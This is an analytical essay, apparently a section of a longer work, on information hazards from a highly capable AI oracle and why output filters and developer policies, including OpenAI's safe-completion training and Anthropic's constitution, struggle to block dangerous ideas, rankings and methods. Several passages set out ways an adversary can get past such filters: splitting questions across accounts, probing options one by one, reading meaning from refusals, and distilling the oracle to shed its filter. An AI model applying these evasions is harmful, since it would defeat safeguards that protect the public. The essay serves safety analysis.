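*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) arranges what researchers can release about a risky program in eight levels. The lowest is the mere idea, followed by a concept paper and an outline of the code, and the highest is a ready-made product. The fewer details the researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce their work. Cutting details from an answer therefore reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but does little to stop the most skilled.

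### Three difficulties for a filter

An idea can be very short, and a writer can word it in many ways. "The latch and the bolt share one spring" is eight words long. If a longer explanation had eight parts and the oracle could express each in five ways, it could write 5^8, or 390,625, versions. It could also draw a diagram, or just describe how the bolt moves when someone presses the latch.

A good classifier would catch a simple paraphrase of a dangerous idea, because developers train classifiers on reworded and translated examples. It is harder to block the idea without also blocking harmless texts that express it. A lock maker might advertise in a sales brochure that a single spring drives both latch and bolt, which makes the lock cheap and smooth to use. A classifier that recognised this idea in any wording would block the brochure and the repair manual. A long stretch of a pathogen's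 genome is easier to filter because few ordinary documents contain one.

A reader can also infer the idea from an answer that never states it. Suppose the lock has 60 parts, four of them springs, and the maker asks only for a parts list for a safer version. The new list has a fifth spring, attached to the bolt. A locksmith who compares the two lists will see what was wrong with the old lock, although neither mentions a fault.

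To catch a dangerous general idea, a filter would have to draw every inference that a skilled reader might draw, including inferences from several answers together. With 100 published answers, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, but the filter would have to identify the few that aren't. A filter much less capable than the oracle would miss some that a reader with a good AI of his own might find.

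The last difficulty is that the asker often wants the dangerous idea itself. The lock maker asked which fault a thief could exploit, and the answer is the shared spring. Making the answer vaguer doesn't help, because the maker and the thief are looking for the same fault. If the oracle says only that the fault lies in the springs, it narrows the search from 60 parts to four for both of them.

Some askers, such as a director who only has to decide whether to recall the lock, need only a plain "yes". But the engineers who have to repair the lock and make sure that next year's model doesn't have the same fault need to understand what went wrong. A filtered answer must still be useful, and an answer without the idea isn't useful to them.

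### The line in developers' rules

AI developers have mostly responded by restricting how much detail their models give. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains a rule headed "Don't provide information hazards". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a newer edition, from 18 August 2026, but mention no change to this rule.

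OpenAI illustrates the rule with methamphetamine. The model may give a general overview of the drug, name its chemical components and explain its dangers. It must not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, even to someone who says they are asking out of historical interest. The model may translate or summarise dangerous text that a user supplies, because the user already has it. But it must not correct the text or fill in missing parts.

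OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided that the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. There are good reasons for this principle. A model that refused to discuss how diseases spread or why locks fail would be much less useful to students and engineers, and people can find these ideas in libraries anyway.

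### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI also trains its models to stay on the permitted side of this line. It used to train them to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a failure of this approach in o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. When asked in dry technical language how to set off a material used in fireworks from a distance, o3 gave a full answer with specifications. It refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to".

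Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore trained models to judge the answer they are about to give. During the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without operational detail. In the second stage, the model writes answers and other models score them. One score, s, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and the other, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

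r = h × s

so an answer earns a high reward only if it is both helpful and safe. A severe violation makes s zero, and then no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. An answer can also earn a high h indirectly, for instance by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else that would help.

Invented scores for four answers to the lock maker show the effect.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
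| The fault, the repair and the tool's exact dimensions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fault, the repair and a rough description of the tool | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The fault and the repair | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model learns to give the third answer, which leaves out the tool but contains the whole idea, only because the policy treats the idea as safe. If the policy gave any explanation of the fault a safety score of 0.1, the third answer would earn 0.07, less than the refusal, and the model would learn to refuse. The formula makes the model follow the policy closely, but the people who write the policy still have to decide what counts as safe.

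The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe sets the threshold at "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Its examples include procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation (supplying ideas). General help is still permitted, so a user who asks for the most effective strategies of car thieves may get a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user says that he intends harm, the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise give.

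### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of one model that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them to refuse or to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first product to use the new training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
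|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers judged the remaining pairs equally helpful. The controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

The failures also became milder. On 620 requests related to biological risk, automatic graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same requests, the version with safe completions was no safer overall, but it scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That version was slightly less safe on plainly malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though its extra failures were probably minor.

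This is good evidence that a model can be more helpful without giving away more dangerous detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and adds these to it.

But the results are little evidence of how well a filter catches dangerous ideas. The automatic safety graders counted an answer as unsafe only if it broke the policy, so an answer that gave a dangerous idea in general terms could count as safe. The human reviewers could object to such an idea, but only if they noticed it. OpenAI chose them for their record on office-type knowledge work, and few of them would recognize a sentence that might save a virologist a year of work.

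### What the line concedes

In practice, the line stops data and lets most ideas through. OpenAI could also block some ideas under the bans on "strategic insights" and ideation, but a grader would have to recognise that an idea was unusually useful to a wrongdoer. A lack of detail is much easier to recognise, and both documents use it to describe permitted answers, with words such as "general" and "high-level".

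A rule that lets general overviews through the filter adds little risk when the model mostly repeats what people already know. Such a model's overview of car theft contains methods that thieves have used for years, and any further harm would come mainly from drawing attention to public ideas. An oracle's overview might include a method that no thief has thought of, described just as generally as the others. The same rule would therefore let through more dangerous ideas as the system became more capable.

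OpenAI's condition that the methods be commonly known could exclude the new method. But if nobody had noticed the shared spring before, the condition would also exclude the answer the lock maker needs. If a filter enforced it strictly, the oracle could only repeat what people already know about any subject with a criminal use.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the American nuclear laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how far prepared people could get without secret data. It paid young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified information. Three took part in all, with basic technical and computing support from the laboratory. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because the laboratory wanted to know how easily yet another country could acquire the bomb.

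The team finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. This is strong evidence that keeping a blueprint secret does not stop trained people from producing their own design.

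The experiment is weaker evidence about what the idea alone can do. The physicists had an excellent education and about 20 years of open literature, which contained far more than the idea of a fission bomb. They also never had to obtain the nuclear material or manufacture the parts, so the experiment tested only whether a small team could design a weapon.

Outsiders can't check the design either, because the results are not public, according to the Nuclear Museum. The reactions of people with security clearance to their briefings helped convince two of the physicists, Selden and Dobson, that they had succeeded. The civilian officials were stunned, while the scientists were not surprised. Two other experts, Eby and Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but the government has blacked out so much of it that their objections are unclear.

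### Proof that something can be done

The physicists also knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, since the United States had used two in 1945. Proof of feasibility is a kind of idea hazard, and it can be even shorter than the idea itself. Suppose a new process would be worth $100 million to a laboratory and cost $20 million to develop, and its experts think there is a 10% chance that the process is possible. The expected gain is $10 million, so the laboratory doesn't start. If someone demonstrates the process, and the laboratory is then 60% confident of repeating it, the expected gain rises to $60 million and the project becomes worthwhile. A truthful oracle could have the same effect by answering "yes" when asked whether the process is possible. A filter can't shorten that answer or remove details from it, and blocking it leaves the asker with no answer.

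Researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had to decide what to do with a proof of this kind. Their program proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on the security risks of new technology, they made it look for toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

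Urbina and colleagues withheld the molecules but reported that their program could propose them. They had never considered the danger themselves and wanted to warn other researchers, most of whom probably hadn't either. They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to produce them again.

Urbina and colleagues were clearly right to withhold their list of molecules, because it was useful to an attacker and unnecessary for the warning. But a company with a comparable program could produce its own list once it had the idea. The researchers made none of the molecules and only predicted their toxicity, so their work doesn't show how many would be usable weapons. No one knows whether the warning has protected people more than it has helped attackers.

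### Is execution the real obstacle?

The usual reply is that an idea is much easier to come up with than to carry out. Many people have thought of robbing a bank, but few have the skill or nerve to do it. The two historical cases support this, since one ended with a design and the other with a list, and both left the hardest physical work undone. Hagendorff also grants that few people have advanced skills, which makes abuse less likely when someone has to work out a method from a bare description.

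Suppose 1,000 people with bad intentions read a dangerous idea, and one in 1,000 of them can carry it out. The expected number of successful attempts is one. If help with the details raised the proportion to one in ten, the expected number would be 100. A rule that lets ideas through but blocks details can therefore prevent most of the harm, as long as the details remain hard to get.

A filter on data is less effective once a dangerous general idea has got through, because the idea shows the reader which details to ask for and the oracle can supply them. For example, a thief who wants to open a lock can't ask for the tool, because the filter would block the answer. But once he knows about the lock's shared spring, he can ask how thin a strip of steel must be to pass through a gap of a certain width, and later how to bend spring steel without cracking it. Honest hobbyists ask these questions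 too, so the filter may not block them.

The details may also come from somewhere else. Hagendorff describes how, in 2019, several institutions held back the full versions of risky programs while free websites offered anyone much the same services, such as fake news articles on any topic and convincing photographs of people who don't exist. He expects "deskilling", a steady fall in the knowledge people need to misuse a technology. A reader could take an idea from a guarded oracle to a weaker, unfiltered system, which might be good enough for routine engineering.

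An idea alone is usually worth little, partly because most ideas don't work. Suppose a gang has 50 ideas for opening a safe, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order would take about two years on average. If a truthful oracle tells the gang which idea works, the gang saves nearly all of that time. Testing ideas is normally part of execution, so an oracle can do some of the execution merely by stating an idea.

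How much of the obstacle remains depends on what execution requires. An oracle can't supply nuclear material, money or manual skill, so the reply is still strong where these are scarce, though a sufficiently capable oracle might find a method that needs less of them. The reply is weakest for software attacks, fraud and other crimes that mostly involve producing text or code. A reader with an idea for attacking a program needs little more than a computer and a system that can write the attack.

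## What harm can an answer do by pointing to what is already known?

An answer can help an attacker even if every fact in it has been public for years. For example, a ranking of a lock's 1,000 published weaknesses could help a thief choose which to try first. Bostrom attributes such attention hazards to the amount an attacker has to search through. A simple model shows how much of that search an answer can save.

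### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose an adversary has N options, of which K work. He tries them one at a time in random order and never repeats one. The average number of trials up to and including his first success is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

To see why, we can list all N options in the order in which the adversary would try them. The K working options divide the failures into K + 1 runs, counting those before the first success and after the last. Because the order is random, every run has the same average length, (N − K)/(K + 1). The adversary has to get through the first run and then make one more trial, which succeeds, so adding 1 to this average gives the formula.

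If ten of 1,000 options work and a thief tries them in random order, the ten split the 990 failures into 11 runs of 90 on average, so he needs an average of 91 trials to find one that works. If he wants the single best weakness in the lock, only one option will do, and the average rises to 500.5.

| What the adversary knows | Options left | Options that work | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10 | 91 |
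| The right field | 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| A good shortlist | 20 | 10 | 1.9 |
| A poor shortlist | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| One option that works | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A vague pointer can do most of the harm that an exact one can. No pointer can save the adversary more than 90 trials, and learning the right field already saves him about 82. If a filter replaced the name of one working option with a good shortlist of 20, he would need less than one extra trial.

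In the model, every trial takes the same resources, and the adversary starts with no idea which options are promising. He can see at once whether a trial has worked and can carry on after a failure. None of these assumptions is quite true of real attackers.

A pointer is less useful to someone who already knows the subject. An expert who can rule out 900 of the 1,000 options without discarding any that work needs only 9.2 trials on average, so the good shortlist saves him about seven trials, compared with 89 for a novice. If the expert would have tried a working option first anyway, the shortlist saves him none.

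How much a pointer helps depends on how long each option takes to test and how much it costs. A pointer helps most where testing is slow, since 91 trials take an hour and a half at a minute each but more than seven years at a month each. A pointer to an expensive option may be worthless. Suppose the option that the answer names costs $100 to try and every other option costs $1. If the adversary tries the cheap options first, he has 999 of them, of which nine work, and he will spend $100 on average to find one that works, so the pointer saves him no money.

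A pointer helps an adversary far more if he has only one attempt. A burglar who will go to prison after one mistake has a 1% chance of success if he chooses at random from the 1,000 options. The good shortlist raises that chance to 50%, and a single correct name raises it to 100%.

The adversary must also believe the pointer. Someone who listens to human experts has to allow that they may be mistaken or bluffing. An oracle with a reputation for truthfulness removes that doubt.

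### Why an oracle's answers so often rank

People usually need an oracle because there are too many published facts and they don't know which to act on. A hospital may ask which of 1,000 existing drugs to test first against a new infection, and a city may ask which of its bridges to inspect. The model measures their gain as well as an attacker's, since the hospital's trials also fall from 91 to 1.9.

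An answer can rank things without looking like a ranking. If a city asks how to divide a security budget of $10 million and the oracle assigns $8 million to the water supply, a reader can see that the oracle rates it as the weakest point. If a teacher asks for one example of a dangerous mistake in a chemistry lesson, the answer singles out one mistake from thousands.

A list of a lock's worst faults helps both the burglar and the maker, but it saves the maker more trials because he has to find all ten faults that work, while the burglar needs only one. Without the list, the maker finds the tenth after 910 trials on average, because an average of 90 failures would come after it. (This assumes that he knows there are ten. Otherwise he has to test all 1,000.) With the good shortlist, he finds the tenth after about 19 trials. The list therefore saves the maker about 891 trials and the burglar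 about 89.

This is a good argument for giving defenders such lists, but it covers only the work of finding faults. The maker must also repair them, while the burglar can act as soon as he has read the list, so it matters a great deal who reads it first. If the maker repairs ten faults one after another and each takes a week, a burglar who reads the list on the same day as the maker has ten weeks in which at least one fault is still open.

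### A warning that reached al-Qaeda

At least one adversary wrote that his enemy's warnings had pointed him to a weapon. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message saying this, which Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, sent to Atif on 15 April 1999.

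Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, had kept worrying aloud about how simple it was to make such weapons from materials that anyone could get. He had been reading a book on the subject and attached a list of further references, including articles in *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

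The idea may have come from a television interview in November 1997, in which William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Zawahiri's message is better evidence about his own motives, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie. But the two accounts are compatible, since the Tokyo attack also made Western officials more worried.

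The programme failed. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained that he had too little money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment, and its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 failed too. The warnings shortened al-Qaeda's search, but the group still had to carry out the idea, which is the harder part with biological weapons.

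The warnings may have wasted al-Qaeda's time, because they made the weapon sound much easier to produce than it was. In the model, they resemble a shortlist on which nothing works. Human experts who exaggerate a danger can accidentally mislead their enemies in this way, but a truthful oracle would describe the difficulty correctly. If someone asked it for the option best suited to a small group with little money, it would name a different weapon.

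A ban can also point people to the thing it bans. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Geneva protocols, in which Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons. Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War.

### Why the text does not show the hazard

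Lewis and colleagues argue that how dangerous a piece of information is depends partly on who might misuse it. If the likely wrongdoers are a few highly skilled people, they probably know the easy discoveries already or will soon make them, so publishing those discoveries does little harm and helps everyone else. If the likely wrongdoers are numerous and unskilled, even an easy discovery may be one that most of them would never make alone. This fits the model, in which the same shortlist saves a novice 89 trials and an expert seven.

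An attention hazard therefore only partly passes the first of the three tests for a filter. The harm comes from the difference between the ranking and what the reader already knew, and a filter can find the ranking in the text but not the difference.

It fails the second test for the same reason. A filter set for the novice would have to flag inspection schedules, recall notices and security budgets, while one set for the expert would let through nearly every ranking of public facts. Comparing answers with published literature helps a filter recognise a listed genome, but it doesn't help here, because a filter that treats publication as a sign of safety will pass the answers that carry this hazard.

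The third test is no easier to meet. A filter can destroy the ranking by putting the 1,000 weaknesses in alphabetical order, but then the maker is back to 910 trials. It could instead dilute the shortlist by adding 80 sound parts and truthfully calling the result a list of parts to check. The burglar would then need 9.2 trials instead of 1.9, and the maker about 92 instead of 19. With ten faults in the lock, any such dilution adds ten times as many trials for the maker as for the burglar.

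### The exemption for public information

AI developers' published policies are often more lenient about information that anyone can find. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes in general terms how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to consider, among other things, how much difference its answer would make, which may be little if the information is freely available.

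The constitution illustrates this with a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Claude should imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and those who mean harm gain little from the answer. Claude may therefore explain which chemicals not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if the user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases, even if the instructions are available elsewhere.

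Anthropic treats whether information is already public as one consideration among several. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude must never give significant help with a biological weapons attack.

OpenAI's first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, had a broader exemption. The Verge Today's *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence* reproduces its rule on information hazards, which barred instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Otherwise, the model should by default provide information that had reasonable other uses or was "generally easy to find online". The later policy behind OpenAI's safe-completion training has a similar allowance for commonly known methods.

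These exemptions are mostly sensible for present systems. A model that refused to repeat what the first page of a web search shows would annoy many people and protect very few. But a fact can be freely available and still be hard to find. All 1,000 of the adversary's options may be on public websites, so each one qualifies for the exemption on its own, yet an answer that names the right one still saves him 90 trials. Lewis and colleagues use a similar standard when they say that, to count as high-risk, information should add significantly to what is already widely available. The standard works if "available" takes into account the time a particular reader would need to find the fact and recognise its importance.

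A filter could apply the exemption more accurately by checking whether the user or the oracle chose the method. In Anthropic's example, the user has already narrowed the search to household chemicals, and the answer narrows it a little further. If someone instead asks for the easiest way to hurt everyone in an apartment building, the oracle might reply with the same public sentence about household chemicals, but it would have chosen that method from everything ever published. A filter with access to both the question and the answer can detect this difference without information about the reader.

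An adversary can get around this refinement by asking about one named option after another and making the selection himself. If the oracle truthfully answers whether each would work, he needs an average of 91 questions instead of 91 experiments, and each question takes seconds. To prevent this, the exemption would have to cover public information about an option but not the oracle's verdict on it, or someone would have to limit the number of questions.

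Summaries raise the same problem. OpenAI lets its models summarise dangerous text that the user already has. But a user who supplies 1,000 published papers and asks for a one-page summary has the facts without knowing which ones matter, and he would learn that from an oracle's summary.

### When suppression draws attention

Blocking dangerous answers that point to public facts can backfire, as the suppression of *Spycatcher* did. Bostrom adds that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. People also find secrets attractive for their own sake.

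A filter can cause this problem by itself, and its refusals reveal more the better it is at recognising danger. Suppose a thief asks the oracle about each of the 1,000 weaknesses, and the filter blocks 20 of the answers, including those about all ten weaknesses that work. At ten seconds a question, he has a shortlist of 20 in less than three hours. He then needs 1.9 trials on average to find a weakness that works, instead of 91.

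The filter can't disguise a refusal by making the oracle say it doesn't know, because that would be false. It could block all questions about weaknesses, which would reveal nothing about any particular weakness but would also turn away the lock maker. Or it could block some harmless answers on purpose. If it also blocked a tenth of the 980 harmless ones, the thief would have 118 blocked answers to test and would need 10.8 trials on average, so the 98 deliberate false positives would add about nine trials. The filter would also have to block the same answers every time, or the thief could ask again and rule out those that got through.

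Lewis and colleagues observe that a public quarrel over whether to release information also publicises it and shows wrongdoers which approaches worry the experts. It can even bring notoriety to researchers who want it. In their example, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in September 2011 that his team had made a dangerous bird flu virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the work, and the dispute drew in two governments and the World Health Organization. By then the board could no longer hide that the result existed. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise scientists to look for such hazards before they start an experiment. An oracle's operators could similarly examine a question before the oracle answers it, although the asker would still notice a refusal.

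### Defenders also need to know where to look

Secrecy also keeps information from defenders. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment. As Lewis and colleagues point out, this also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than people feared.

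In 2001, Australian researchers reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone might alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the case for publishing has to be stronger here than for the toxin, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

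They recommend releasing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. That may mean checking who receives it, or publishing a discovery without drawing attention to its possible misuse. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an essay on the risks of sharing biological information, note that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring nearly all the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. This would suit the lock maker, who can repair the lock without the public seeing the oracle's ranking. It doesn't work when the people who need the warning are numerous or unknown.

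The scientists who warned about mirror life risked pointing others towards it. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Adamala had earlier worked towards making a mirror cell herself.

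The warning about mirror bacteria alerted everyone, including any would-be attacker, to a possibility that few people had taken seriously. There was still a strong case for publishing it. The most immediate danger was that well-meaning scientists would build a mirror cell without realising the risk, and a private warning to one laboratory would not have reached the others. An attacker could do little with the idea, because the article's authors thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks, and much of the debate since has been about which research to restrict, as mirror-image molecules may be useful in medicine and can't reproduce on their own. Nobody can tell whether the article also gave someone a harmful idea. If an oracle had issued the same warning, the delay would have offered less protection,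 because a reader could have asked the oracle how to make a mirror bacterium sooner.

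## What can be learned by imitating an answer?

A ranking helps a reader choose among known options, but an answer can also show him a method that he can copy and use on problems the answer never mentions. Suppose a student sees someone add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them. The first and last make 101, as do the second and second-last, and the 50 pairs come to 5,050. The student can now add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in seconds (500 pairs of 1,001, or 500,500), although nobody has told him how to do that sum.

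Bostrom's template hazard covers cases like this, but he doesn't explain what a template is. He writes that presenting one "enables distinctive modes of information transfer and thereby creates risk". His examples of the copied firm and the bad role model are clearer. He calls a firm's processes implicit forms of information, and he thinks a role model can influence people even if they know he is bad and would rather not be influenced. He also suggests that anyone who wants a good writing style should avoid reading too much trash. In each example, the receiver picks up a way of doing things without anyone having to put it into words.

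For an oracle, a template hazard is a risk from an answer that conveys a way of doing things in addition to the facts it states. Even the oracle's manner could be a template. An oracle that is always right can safely sound certain, but a doctor who imitates its tone will sound just as certain when he is wrong.

### A worked solution

Suppose the oracle looks for faults in locks by listing every moving part and asking what else could move it, and this method finds a usable fault in 30 of the 200 models on sale. An answer that names only the shared spring exposes one model, but explaining the method as well exposes all 30, along with any future locks that have similar faults.

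The obvious remedy is to release the result without the working. If the method has its own paragraph, a filter can remove it, and the maker still learns the fault and the repair. The maker loses little, because it can ask again when it has a new model to examine. An engineering school that asked how to find such faults would lose the whole answer. Cutting the working also makes the result harder to check. A truthful oracle's result would still be correct, but directors may be unwilling to pay for a recall based on a conclusion they can't follow.

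A reader may also be able to reconstruct a method from several results. Suppose the oracle reports faults in five locks, and every fault involves a part that does two jobs. A locksmith who compares the answers will start looking for such parts, even though none of the answers explains how the oracle found the fault. He could infer a single dangerous idea in the same way, but a method also lets him find faults in locks that the oracle has never discussed.

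The method is hardest for a filter to assess without information about the reader. "List every part that moves" is sensible advice for anyone who inspects lifts or washing machines, and the text doesn't mention a target. A filter that blocked general methods for finding faults would block much of engineering. It could instead block only unusually powerful methods, but it would then have to work out what a new method can do on problems that nobody has tried yet.

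### Know-how written out as steps

People often learn practical skills by working beside someone who has them. An apprentice locksmith learns how hard to press on a tool by watching and trying, and his teacher may never have described it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology, call this tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them defining it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

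MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them rather than copy them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, included the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

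The two sociologists summarised part of their evidence in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, at first thought the difficulty was in producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

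This is good evidence that the physicists misjudged the work, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written the necessary skills down. A task can need thousands of people because it is long, even if each step would fit in a manual. The young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment later produced a design from open literature, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been written down by then. But they never built anything, and manual skill matters most during construction.

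For an oracle, it matters a great deal whether knowledge is merely unwritten or can't be written down. Experts leave some of what they know unwritten because they have never needed to explain it or haven't noticed that they know it. An oracle that understood the process well enough could write it out. For example, where a locksmith says "press until it feels right", the oracle could give the force and the distance. Other skills come only with practice, though the oracle could still tell a reader what he did wrong on his last attempt.

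### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much current AI helps beginners with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the product was a virus used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. The models ran without safety classifiers.

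Of the 77 people with language models, four (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The largest difference in a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

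The result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but less so than the bare comparison suggests. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. People with the models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

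The models help far more with written problems. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

The trial gives some support to the view that manual skill is the main obstacle and that even a superintelligent oracle would help novices little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows how to handle a flask better than a paragraph does. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

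But some details of the study suggest that an oracle could help a novice more than these models did. More than half of the group without language models managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice can't easily spot. A truthful oracle would not make these errors, and a very capable one could also tell a novice what he should have asked. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore can't be assumed to apply to an oracle. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate even for today's frontier AI.

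A filter would have trouble catching this kind of help because it comes in small pieces. The participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. An explanation of why a batch of cells died looks the same whether the user is a student or is practising for something harmful. A filter that read the whole conversation might detect a harmful purpose, but a patient user could split the questions between accounts.

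Complete instructions for growing cells are harmless to give to almost anyone, so a filter can't detect the danger without information about the reader. Removing the steps from every answer fails too, because a hospital technician who asks why her cells are dying wants those steps. A filter works better on the few steps that are mainly useful for making a dangerous organism, because it can treat them as specific data and block them for everyone. General laboratory skill will still get through, and a reader can use it for any purpose.

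### Copying the oracle itself

An AI, like a person, can imitate the oracle's answers. Suppose a rival company collects a million of the oracle's published answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers call this distillation, with the oracle as the teacher and the company's model as the student. Developers use it widely to pass abilities from one model to another, often a smaller one.

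Training a student model on the oracle's answers closely resembles Bostrom's example of a firm whose competitor copies its processes. The student would acquire some of the oracle's skill, without its filter and perhaps without its truthfulness. Each of a million answers might be harmless, but together they could still teach the student to reason well about chemistry, and its owner could then ask it about poisons. It is hard to say how much of the oracle's ability would carry over, since a weaker student might learn the style of the answers but little of the thinking behind them.

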